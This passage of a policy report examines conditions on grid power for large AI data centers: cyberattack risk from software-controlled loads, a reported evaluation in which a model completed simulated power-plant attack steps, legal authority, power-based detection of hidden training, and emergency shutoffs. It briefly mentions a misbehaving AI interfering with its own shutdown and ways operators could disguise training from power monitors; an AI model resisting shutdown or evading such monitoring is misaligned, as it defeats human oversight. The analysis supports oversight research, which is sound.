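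IFP contrasts data centers with aluminum smelters, whose power passes through heavy equipment that takes seconds or minutes to adjust, giving grid operators time to respond. Software controls a data center's load and can drop or restore it in a fraction of a second. An attacker who controlled that software could deliberately cause the sudden losses and repeated swings in load that have so far happened by accident.

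NERC has described such a scenario. In 2019, a faulty Florida power plant set off a widespread oscillation when its output swung by about 200 MW, a fifth of the load of a 1 GW site. Texas can lose 3,200 MW of load at once before its frequency is at risk, so an attacker trying to cause a sudden loss there would have to disconnect several of the largest sites together. This is more plausible if the sites use the same control software or remote-maintenance vendor, because one flaw could then give access to all of them.

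AI is also making skilled attacks easier. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can disrupt a simulated power plant's cooling tower, which takes seven steps. IFP reports that the best model averaged 1.4 steps in March 2026. In May, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all seven in three of ten attempts. IFP acknowledges that real plants and data centers have defenders, and that the simulation doesn't prove the same attack would succeed against them. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release, but IFP expected openly downloadable models to catch up within months.

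There is still no public case of anyone using a data center to attack the grid. IFP writes that the threat isn't hypothetical and points to the sudden loss of 1,500 MW of data center load in Virginia in July 2024, which it says produced a dangerous frequency spike. That event was an accident, and the rise in frequency was small. It is good evidence that data centers can disconnect from the grid together, but it doesn't show that an attacker could make them do so. Security rules of this kind are still justified, because the possible harm is large and the cost of prevention is modest.

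The controls would do less for AI safety in general. They wouldn't stop a thief from copying a model or a paying customer from misusing one. But they would make it harder for a misbehaving AI system to interfere with its own shutdown, provided the computing network cannot reach the power controls.

### What FERC and NERC did with the idea

In its June order to PJM, FERC listed the operating terms it feared were missing from PJM's tariff. The list largely matches the terms SPP already imposes, including remote disconnection, but omits cybersecurity. The list isn't closed, however, and Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) notes that FERC did not rule out more direct action.

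Remote disconnection also makes security more urgent, because a switch that lets PJM disconnect a 500 MW site from a control room gives attackers another target.

According to IFP, the NERC team drafting the first standards for computational loads did not include cyber or physical security among the priorities it named in May 2026. ERCOT was the only commenter to raise security directly, and it recommended leaving the issue for a second phase. IFP wanted FERC to order NERC to include security in the December filing. IFP expected in its brief that data centers would have no binding duties before 2028. That now looks too pessimistic for the first standards, which may take effect in 2027, but it may still prove right for cybersecurity.

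### A lease with conditions

The federal government has once attached safety and security conditions to the use of sites for AI data centers. On January 14, 2025, President Biden signed an executive order that told the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites on federal land for frontier AI data centers. Companies that leased the sites would have to meet strict security standards and evaluate the national-security implications of the models they developed there.

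This went further than IFP's proposal because it covered the AI itself. It was also legally simpler than a grid rule because the government, as landlord, could have set lease terms without showing that they related to electricity.

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before any company had built under it, so nobody knows whether developers would have accepted the terms or how officials would have judged the evaluations. His replacement order still offered federal land but concentrated on faster permits. The revocation shows that conditions set by executive order are weak, especially for sites that take years to build, because the next president can cancel them. The order would also have applied only to companies that wanted to lease federal land, and all five of today's largest sites went ahead without such a lease.

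### Disclosure, certification and graded access

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk would go much further and apply conditions to any very large data center, wherever it is. Their proposal has three parts.

A data center operator applying for a large grid connection would first disclose whether the site will train or serve frontier models, who its main customers are, which governments or foreign companies can use it, and how it could be shut down. The information would go to officials responsible for AI and national security, since a grid operator has no use for most of it. These officials now depend heavily on what the companies choose to tell them.

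A qualified AI authority would then check the claims, so the utility wouldn't have to understand them. Utilities already rely on a building or fire inspector to approve a customer's wiring before they switch on the power. An AI authority's certificate could work the same way.

The consequences would be graded. A certified site might move through the queue faster, get uninterrupted service or receive permission to expand, while an uncertified site might get a smaller connection or service that the utility could interrupt. Graded terms are more credible than a flat refusal because officials will hesitate to strand a $20 billion project over a paperwork failure but may well withhold its next 200 MW.

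An electrical inspector works from a detailed code, and two inspectors looking at the same panel will usually agree. There is no comparable code for frontier models, and Congress has not created a federal body with the power to approve or reject them. Without that body, the certificate would be either a formality or a matter of somebody's opinion. If Congress did create one, it could also give the agency power to fine developers or forbid a release, and conditions on grid access would only supplement those powers. They might still be useful, because a company can keep operating for years while it fights a fine in court, but it cannot run a new cluster without electricity.

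Disclosure is the most practical of the three parts because it doesn't depend on any of this. Its weakness is that a site's use can change. A campus that opened as an inference center could be used to train a frontier model on the same chips a year later, so operators would have to report again whenever the use changed, and someone would have to inspect the site from time to time.

### The moratorium bills

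The broadest proposal in Congress would stop AI data center construction everywhere until AI safeguards become law. Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* as S. 4214. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), as H.R. 9442 on June 24 with nine cosponsors, and others have joined since. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee in March, and the House bill went mainly to Energy and Commerce. In late August, LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) showed no further action on either.

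The bills would forbid building or upgrading an "artificial intelligence data center". A site would count if its owner used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bills don't define. It would also count if it could draw more than 20 MW and had either liquid cooling or equipment able to deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack. An inspector could apply this second test by looking at the equipment, without finding out what the computers were doing. Racks of ordinary web servers seldom need 20 kW, while those in the 83,000-chip cluster need about 50 kW each.

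To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that met several conditions and expressly lifted it. One condition is that the federal government review and approve AI products before release, to ensure they are safe and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". Others concern jobs, shared wealth, electricity bills, the climate, subsidies, union labor and local communities' right to refuse a site.

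This is a poorly targeted AI safety measure because it doesn't make a developer's access depend on its conduct. A company that passed every known safety test still couldn't build new data centers, while a careless one could keep training in those it already had. The required review would cover products before release, so it might miss models that a company used only internally.

The Energy Department would have to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, covering its energy and water use, emissions, noise, finances and jobs. The reports would not have to cover the models trained there or the customers who use them. The department could issue subpoenas and inspect sites, but only to enforce the moratorium and check those reports.

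The sponsors would answer that delay is part of the purpose. Sanders's Senate office says in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that the legislation would slow AI development to give democracy a chance to catch up. Halting construction is a reasonable way to slow AI development, since more computing power is one of the drivers of progress. The effect would be gradual, because finished clusters would keep running and software would keep improving.

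The bills' prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On November 17, a group of current and incoming House members called for their passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the House floor. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, has also called for a national moratorium. But both bills expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and President Trump, whose administration promotes data center construction, could veto them.

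The AI conditions are also the part most likely to disappear in a compromise, because anger about electricity prices could produce a majority for a pause without them. VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*, a reprint of a Washington Examiner story, reports that Hawley, of Missouri, became the first Republican senator to call for a federal data center moratorium. He would end it once Congress guaranteed that taxpayers would face no rate increases. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes a similar proposal for Georgia from Senator Raphael Warnock, with exceptions that depend on utility bills, pollution, noise and secret deals.

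### What federal law allows

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, under which NERC develops its standards, offers the best legal basis for a security condition. It defines "reliable operation" as running the system within its limits so that a sudden disturbance, "including a cybersecurity incident", does not cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures. It also allows standards to require cybersecurity protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* notes that NERC's mandatory standards for critical infrastructure already include physical security and cybersecurity.

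Section 215 covers companies that use the bulk power system, and FERC relied on that section when it ordered standards for computational loads in July. A rule limited to software that can move hundreds of megawatts would probably survive the objection that a data center's private software is not part of the system.

The definition also gives regulators a fairly clear test for other conditions, which is whether the failure they want to prevent could make the grid unstable or start a cascade. Someone taking over a site's load controls could do that, but the theft of a trained model could not, however serious for national security, and neither could a model that helped a customer design a weapon.

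Section 215 also has express limits. NERC and FERC cannot use it to order new lines or power plants, and PolicyRisk's *Title 16*, a plain-language summary of the law, adds that they cannot set general rules on adequacy or on the safety of electric facilities and service. Since Congress withheld authority over electric safety, it is hard to argue that it implicitly gave them authority over AI safety.

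A lawyer might also argue that a cluster serving a frontier model may threaten reliable operation through its customers, because such models can help attackers break into power plants. This reading is too broad, since it would let NERC regulate any software company whose products a hacker might use.

The laws giving FERC its older powers over rates and transmission service use broader terms, including "public interest", but the Supreme Court has read them narrowly. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups wanted FERC's predecessor to ban racial discrimination in employment by the companies it regulated, and the Court refused to require it. The Court held that "public interest" in a regulatory law takes its meaning from the law's purposes and is not "a broad license to promote the general public welfare". The main purpose of the power and gas laws was plentiful supply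 at reasonable prices.

The Court let the power commission consider the consequences of discrimination only where they affected rates. For instance, the commission could refuse to let a company charge its customers for the cost of losing a discrimination lawsuit. Similarly, if regulators elsewhere might shut down a developer's models and leave a new power line unneeded, FERC could require more collateral so that other customers didn't pay for the line. It could not refuse service in order to stop the models. AI safety very likely lies outside its mission, as racial discrimination in employment lay outside the power commission's.

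FERC seems to see its role the same way. In its June order, it called itself "a creature of statute" with only the authority Congress has assigned it. Courts have also given agencies less leeway since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

### The ban on undue discrimination

Utilities and grid operators under FERC's authority must not discriminate unduly among customers, so they need a reason connected with the service to treat customers differently. Two 500 MW clusters with identical equipment and patterns of demand put the same burden on the grid, even if one trains a frontier model and the other renders films. A grid operator would therefore struggle to justify giving them different terms.

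Differences in electrical behavior are easier to defend, and FERC has accepted a separate category for large loads in SPP based on size and voltage. Cost alone has not always been enough to justify separate treatment. *Governing the Energy Bottleneck*, by Wiseman and McHale, describes how FERC in 2024 blocked a special wholesale rate meant to cover the costs of large loads, specifically cryptocurrency mining.

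IFP's bargain should pass this test. A site with poorly protected controls poses a greater risk to the grid, especially if the grid operator relies on it to curtail when told to. FERC would also attach the condition to an optional benefit, so nobody would lose ordinary service by declining it.

### What states could do

State commissions have wider powers over a cluster because they regulate the retail sale of electricity. They can approve special contracts and set terms for a class of customers. But each commission has only the powers its legislature has granted, usually over rates, reliability and quality of service, and utilities still have a duty to serve. A commission that refused power because of an AI model, without a law authorizing it to, would probably lose in court for much the same reason FERC would.

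A legislature has far more freedom to set conditions, and could make compliance with a state AI law a term of electric service for very large data centers. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A utility could confirm compliance with this kind of duty from a certificate. But none of the five largest sites is in California, and a state that attached AI conditions to electric service might have few frontier clusters on its grid to apply them to. A developer could also claim that federal law overrides the condition or that the state is interfering with interstate commerce.

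The sorting below is a judgment about what courts would probably accept, since none of them has ruled on conditions like these.

| Condition | Law probably needed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secure controls for load and backup power | Existing federal law | Section 215 names cybersecurity |
| Reporting the type of computing to grid planners | Existing federal law | Training and web hosting load the grid differently |
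| Reporting a site's main AI customers to an AI authority | New state law, or Congress for a national rule | The customers' names don't affect reliability |
| Protecting trained models from theft | Congress | The purpose is national security |
| Passing a model evaluation before getting power | New state law, or Congress for a national rule | The purpose is AI safety |
| Halting construction nationwide | Congress | FERC leaves siting and construction to the states |

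A rule requiring disclosure of who is asking for power is more likely to be adopted than the table suggests if it is justified by cost. In comments that FERC quotes, one consumer advocate argued that consumers and state officials have a right to know which entities are seeking large connections and how the costs could affect consumers' bills. Such a rule would reveal the applicant's name, but not the AI company renting the chips.

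### Quebec's rule for cryptocurrency

At least one electricity supplier already treats computing differently according to its purpose. Hydro-Québec, the province's government-owned utility in Canada, has a separate rate category for "cryptographic use applied to blockchains", in practice mostly cryptocurrency mining. It covers businesses with at least 50 kilowatts of equipment for that use. In 2018, miners attracted by some of the cheapest power in North America had sent the utility a very large number of requests.

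Customers must declare cryptocurrency mining when they request a connection, and Hydro-Québec can refuse an incomplete or incorrect request. If the utility finds within five years that a customer who declared another use is mining, different cost rules apply. The utility can also require miners, with two hours' notice, to cut their demand to 5% of their recent peak for up to 300 hours a year. A 500 MW mine would have to drop to 25 MW. If it otherwise ran constantly, the full 300 hours would cut its annual computing by about 3.3%, thirteen times the 0.25% curtailment rate used in a Duke University estimate of how much flexible load the US grid could take.

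The tariff shows that a utility can write rules about what computers are used for. It has a definition, a declaration, a penalty for misstatement and consequences for service, which are most of the parts a rule for frontier AI would need.

Quebec's tariff for Bitcoin miners would be much harder to apply to AI. Miners use chips that can do little else, so an inspector can tell from the hardware what it is for. AI training and inference often run on the same chips, as does much scientific computing. Quebec was also rationing scarce power among uses that it valued differently, and nobody there claimed that the calculations themselves were dangerous. A US utility under FERC's authority would also have to defend such a category against a claim of undue discrimination. The tariff is a useful model for a legislature that wants to regulate computing by purpose, but it doesn't show that an American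 regulator could impose such a rule on its own.

### Objections and replies

One objection to such conditions is that grid engineers lack expertise in AI models and have urgent work of their own. Advocates of certification reply that engineers would only have to check for a valid certificate. This reply works only if a competent certifying body exists. The objection hardly applies to the security of power controls, because NERC has long experience auditing such systems.

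Delay is a more serious problem. FERC wants connection studies finished in 60 to 90 days, and a separate AI review could easily take longer. The review could run while crews build the substation, in which case it would cause a delay only if it outlasted construction. The owner of a 500 MW cluster costing $20 billion, written off over five years, would then lose about $11 million for every day it stood idle. Losses that large would make companies take the condition seriously, but they would also put officials under heavy pressure to approve the connection.

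The federal government currently favors deploying AI data centers quickly. FERC's June order cites the White House's July 2025 AI plan, which FERC describes as treating rapid deployment as a critical matter of national security. Security controls are consistent with that view, since an attack could deprive the country of both its data centers and its power. Conditions on AI models would meet far more resistance.

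Requiring data centers to disclose their customers could lead to surveillance. A large data center may serve hospitals, newspapers, law firms and political campaigns, and a government could abuse its knowledge of who uses how much computing. A narrow rule would reduce this risk by covering only customers with enough chips to train or serve a frontier model, and by sending their names to the AI authority but not to the utility. The remaining risk would depend on whether the authority's officials follow confidentiality rules.

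Some people worry more about favoritism, for good reason. The ban on undue discrimination exists because a monopoly that can refuse electricity can destroy a business. Any law that let officials withhold electricity because of a customer's purpose would weaken that protection, and a future administration could use such a law to reward friendly AI companies or punish critical ones. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would help. So would limiting officials to a yes-or-no finding on whether a developer has met a stated duty, and barring them from comparing companies' merits.

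The last objection is that investment would go elsewhere. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in Newsweek, calls a nationwide moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response" and would rather make developers pay the costs they cause. IFP warns that slow connections already push companies to look abroad or build their own power supply. To discourage moves abroad, the moratorium bills would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws. The ban could slow such moves, but it would give American chipmakers' customers a reason to turn to other suppliers, and China can already equip large sites with its own chips.

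The objection is much weaker against security controls, which cost little compared with the project and come with a faster connection. It is strongest against conditions that a developer cannot be sure of meeting, such as passing a test that doesn't exist yet. Some bills would also work against each other. According to Newsweek, a bill that Hawley sponsored with Senator Richard Blumenthal would require data centers to have their own power source, to protect other customers from higher electricity bills. If it pushed the largest clusters off the grid, officials would have fewer grid connections to attach conditions to.

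## What can electricity records reveal about a cluster?

Electricity records can show that a large cluster exists, and they support a rough estimate of how much computing it can do. They provide much weaker evidence about what the computers are doing, and almost none about whether that work is dangerous.

### The records and who holds them

| Record | Holder | Contents | Public? | When it appears |
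|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Utility | Location, megawatts by year, start date | Mostly not | Often years before opening |
| Load study and electrical model | Utility and regional planner | Equipment, protection settings, expected behavior | No | Before connection and after major changes |
| Meter data | Utility | Energy used, usually every 15 minutes or hour | No | Within about a day |
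| Fault recordings | Owner of the transmission line | Voltage and current, many times a second | No | After a disturbance, where a recorder exists |
| Air permit | State or local regulator | Number and size of generators or turbines | Yes | Before the generators go in |
| EU energy report | National governments and the European Commission | Yearly energy and water use, waste heat | Only as totals | Months after the year ends |

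Utilities generally treat connection requests and load studies as private business information, though parts of them become public when a state commission reviews a special contract or a new line. These files could soon become more informative, because NERC's May 2026 alert asks planners to collect details that outsiders have to guess: each site's lowest and highest load by season, its expansion schedule, and the share of its load that goes to computing equipment.

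Meter data are nearly current. About 85% of US commercial meters are smart meters that record electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. Officials usually need the customer's consent or a legal order to get the readings, but the paper notes that US search law protects businesses less than homes and allows administrative warrants.

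Air permits are the main public power record. Diesel generators pollute, so a data center normally needs a permit for them, and many local governments post the documents online. Permit applications for gas turbines often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

The European Union has the broadest reporting duty, but none of the five largest AI sites is in Europe. Under rules from 2024, data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must report to an EU database each May for the previous calendar year, so a cluster that opened in January 2026 would first appear in May 2027. The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU.

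### Does a large site exist?

Satellites can find a gigawatt campus without a utility's records. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites reliably detect data centers larger than about 10 MW. Each of the five largest AI sites is more than 60 times that size.

Epoch AI located Amazon's data centers in Mississippi after reading only that they were in Madison County. Its researchers scanned satellite images for freshly cleared land, found buildings that might be data centers, and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Thermal cameras on drones can help show when a site starts running.

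This work still misses a lot. Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%, and sites below 100 MW could account for much of the rest. Others do similar work but don't always publish it. According to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model to companies.

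Meter data could help find undeclared sites. An AI cluster runs around the clock, while most businesses close at night and have an average load of about half their peak. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* found only six whose average load was typically above 90% of their peak. A utility could flag customers with such steady loads for a visit.

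Utilities have found hidden electricity use before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, used about 9,000 devices to find gaps between the power entering each part of its network and the power its customers' meters recorded. It cut the theft by more than 80%. By the paper's estimate, each growing site drew only 20 to 40 kW, so a hidden cluster of tens of megawatts should be far easier to find if it takes its power from the grid.

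### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment indicates its size. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images, measures their fans and floor area, and estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It then calculates

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

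total site power = computing power × peak overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The peak overhead is the ratio of the whole site's power to the power of its computing equipment. Its default value is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and from this estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out to about 212 MW.

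Few checks give such good results. The product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be half or double the estimate, depending on how the owner runs it. Where the researchers had other evidence to compare, their results were 77% to 118% of the comparison figures. But they had tuned the model partly on the same evidence, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the model is accurate. Overall, they make the more cautious claim that four in five estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

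The largest mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model doesn't work on them.

Permits and company statements help to catch such errors. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Adding up the generators in a permit now tends to underestimate the power of the largest AI sites, because some of them install little backup.

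### From megawatts to computing

Two formulas convert power into training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model:

chips = site power ÷ power per chip, including overheads

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that real training achieves, and 40% is a common assumption.

The number of chips a 50 MW site can run depends on how much power each chip needs. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* calculates that an H100 uses about 1 kW in operation, including its share of the server's power. A 40% overhead for cooling and losses brings that to 1.4 kW. The production cluster described earlier, with 83,000 of the more recent Nvidia GB200 chips, needs about 1.38 kW per chip in its racks, or 1.66 kW with a 20% overhead.

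| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Site power per chip | 1.4 kW | 1.66 kW |
| Chips on 50 MW | 35,700 | 30,200 |
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers (operations per second) | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Time to 10²⁵ operations | 8.2 days | 3.8 days |
| Time to 10²⁶ operations | 82 days | 38 days |

Two legal thresholds in force in 2026 fall in this range. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier developers sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in a federal reporting rule that President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

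A 50 MW site can therefore cross the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a week or less. At the same utilization, Colossus 2 could do so in under five hours if every chip worked on one run. All five of the largest sites could reach 10²⁶ in less than four days. For sites this big, even a poor estimate of power can show that the developer could cross a threshold, but not that it did, because the thresholds apply to the operations that go into one model, while a site's power covers everything that runs there. A model's training may also be spread over several sites.

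An analyst who estimates the number of chips from a connection request may also get twice the true figure, since sites typically use only about half the power requested.

### How the errors multiply

Suppose an estimate of site power is accurate to within a factor of 1.4. The analyst doesn't know whether the site has H100s or GB200s, which adds a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the midpoint. The utilization estimate might be off by a factor of 1.25. The run could use anywhere from a quarter of the site to all of it, a factor of 2 on either side of one half. All of these figures except the 1.4 are illustrative.

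If every error went the same way, the result would be wrong by 1.4 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 2, or a factor of 5.3. Independent errors partly cancel, and the usual way to combine them is

combined factor = exp √[(ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.25)² + (ln 2)²] ≈ 2.5

If the best estimate were 10²⁵ operations, the true figure could then be anywhere from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵. Better photographs would hardly narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty is about what is inside the building. If the analyst knew that the run used the whole site, the combined factor would fall to about 1.8.

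The number format used in training adds another difficulty. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which both chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Switching to 8-bit would halve all the times in the table but change the site's power draw by much less.

An exact meter wouldn't solve the problem, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show. They start from a simple relationship:

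energy used = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

A meter measures total energy, but the energy per operation isn't fixed. On an Nvidia A100 chip, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, a 25-fold spread. Most of the spread came from the number format, and the values being multiplied accounted for a factor of almost two.

The researchers then asked how much undeclared work an operator could hide behind declared work. They assumed that an inspector could confirm the declared work and its format. In the worst case, an inspector relying on energy alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could do in the same period. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format than the declared work. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 times the chip's capacity. The worst-case limit falls to 0.059 if the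 inspector can also rerun the declared work, observe the chip's clock speed and make some assumptions about the hidden work. However, nobody has a deployable way to observe the clock. The measurements cover one model of chip, and Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the limit to a whole facility.

### What kind of work does the site run?

Hourly billing data can hint at whether a cluster is used for training or inference. At that resolution, training looks like a steady industrial load, while inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly activity, as Mughees and colleagues describe. But a cryptocurrency mine also draws steady power, as does a site that processes documents in bulk all night.

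Faster measurements can detect the drop in power at the end of each training step. In 2026, several groups published tests of this that achieved high accuracy on small hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the traces into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on.

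*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used once-a-second readings from the chips' own sensors for the simpler task of detecting whether a chip was training, and reached 98.2% accuracy. The tests covered nine types of Nvidia chip over 1,404 runs, but never more than eight chips together. An operator controls the software that reports these readings, so an inspector could rely on them only if the hardware prevented tampering. In both studies, accuracy fell to between 40 and 50% in the hardest cases, when an operator deliberately disguised the training in a way that was new to the detection software.

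A different approach is to learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 running a small model. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work at the start.

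Metering a whole site's power is much easier than putting a probe on every chip in a frontier cluster. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a method that searches a site's total power for a rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second and follows it as it drifts. From a single five-minute window of data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 such windows, so a site that did only inference would set off about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combine windows over a longer period, which lowers the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per run.

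These traces were simulated. The researchers had no measurements from a real facility, and they built the inference part themselves, based on how such systems schedule work. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, also had no measurements from a whole facility. They measured real H100 servers ten times a second, then used a model to scale the results up to a data center. Nobody has yet published an accuracy figure for telling training from inference at a real large cluster.

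The closest thing to a field test is the Virginia data center whose load cycled much as a training run's would. Engineers detected the pattern with ordinary grid instruments, which suggests that a signal from the chips can remain detectable at the power line, but they did not identify the workload. At times the load cycled at only 0.2 Hz, below the frequency range the new method searches.

The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A utility's billing meter is unsuitable because it averages over 15 minutes, which is 1,800 times the maximum. Grid monitors that report 30 times a second are fast enough. So are many of the recorders that NERC wants at computational loads, as long as they record continuously and not only during faults. Regulators could end up with suitable instruments for reasons unrelated to AI.

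Power smoothing, which grid operators increasingly want, weakens these signals, and so does running a mix of jobs behind one meter. The method detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other machinery can produce similar signals. Some bulk inference has a similar rhythm, as does the power-management circuit on at least one common chip.

### Is the work dangerous?

Two training runs of the same size on the same chips will draw practically the same power, even if one model is trained on novels and the other on papers about how viruses spread. A model's danger depends on what it can do and who can use it, and electricity records don't show either.

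Rahman and Tajdari consider this limitation an advantage, because an inspector can check for training without seeing the model or its data. That makes monitoring easier for companies to accept. The same limitation means someone still has to test the model or examine the developer's records.

Laws use compute thresholds to get around this problem. They treat a very large training run as a reason to look more closely, which is sensible as long as the most dangerous models are also among the largest. A small model adapted for a harmful purpose would fall below any threshold, and its training might use no more electricity than an office building.

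### Energy monitoring in proposals for international agreements

The idea of using power data to check on AI comes mostly from work on treaties, where countries would need to verify each other's promises. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) includes energy monitoring among the 12 methods it identifies. An inspector would compare a known data center's electricity use with the level its owner had reported, and treat an unexplained excess as a possible sign of unauthorized training.

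Later proposals also look at how power use changes over time. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that when Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, power use across the data center jumped by tens of megawatts at a time. They consider such synchronized changes a useful sign of training, but think an operator could probably disguise them by slightly reducing performance.

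Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Five, including those by Wasil and colleagues and Harack and colleagues (2025), would monitor power consumption to find hidden sites. Four would take measurements outside the chips at declared sites to check what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues propose both, while Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) propose only the checks at declared sites. In Baker's version, according to Kimpson, inspectors would record the electrical signatures of permitted work on their own hardware and compare them with those from the operator's hardware.

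Few of these researchers expect energy monitoring to be enough alone. The system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient combines power measurements with tamper-proof cameras, controls built into the chips, repeat runs of declared work, and inspectors with physical access. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, as dangerous models come to need less computing. Kimpson and colleagues similarly find that, at declared sites, power monitoring limits hidden computing "only weakly on its own". *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* makes the most optimistic claim, that a modest meter outside the operator's control can make hidden training both detectable and expensive. That claim has not yet been confirmed at a real site.

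Combining the two uses may be more promising than using either alone. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* suggests comparing the power that enters a declared site with the power its declared equipment uses, much as BC Hydro did with its customers, but leaves the details to future work. Suppose a site declares 100,000 GB200 chips, which should need about 166 MW. If the substation meter reads 200 MW, the owner would have to explain the other 34 MW, which is enough for about 20,000 more chips. A meter accurate to 0.5% could in principle reveal a discrepancy of 1 MW, or about 600 chips. But cooling power can vary by more than that with the weather, so inspectors would need meters inside the building as well as at the substation.

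## Could the authorities cut power to a cluster in an emergency?

American grid operators can already make some clusters use less power in a shortage, and a 2025 Texas law extends that authority to most large new ones. No federal law clearly lets officials cut power to a cluster because of what an AI system is doing there. Even with such a law, cutting grid power might not stop the computers, because many sites have generators with enough fuel to run for a day or more.

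### Contracts, shortages and AI emergencies

A customer can agree by contract to use less power when asked, even if no emergency has been declared, usually in return for a lower price or an earlier connection. Hydro-Québec's terms for cryptocurrency miners work roughly this way. Texas now offers large customers a connection if they let ERCOT curtail them when local transmission lines reach their limits, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026).

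In a severe shortage, the grid operator can have a customer's power cut without the customer's agreement. When supply still falls short after every other measure, utilities cut off blocks of customers to protect the rest of the grid, a step called firm load shed. At the worst point of the February 2021 winter storm, ERCOT had ordered utilities to cut 20,000 MW. A government can also single out one kind of customer. In January 2022, Kazakhstan's state grid company cut off cryptocurrency miners because the country was short of electricity.

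No government is publicly known to have cut power to a data center because an AI system inside it was behaving dangerously. In a power shortage, a grid operator only needs a cluster to stop drawing power from the grid, so the cluster can switch to its own generators and keep running. An order meant to stop a dangerous AI system would fail if the cluster did the same.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Senate Bill 6 tells the state's utility commission to write connection standards for any new or expanded connection that would take a single site above 75 MW. The commission may lower that threshold but not raise it. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) also creates three ways to reduce a large customer's load in an emergency:

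| Method | Who it covers | When ERCOT can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Run backup generators or cut load | Customers under the 75 MW standards whose backup can carry at least half of the site's demand | In a shortage, once ERCOT has used all its market services except those that steady frequency |
| Firm load shed | Customers of any size that connect at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025 | When utilities are cutting off customers |
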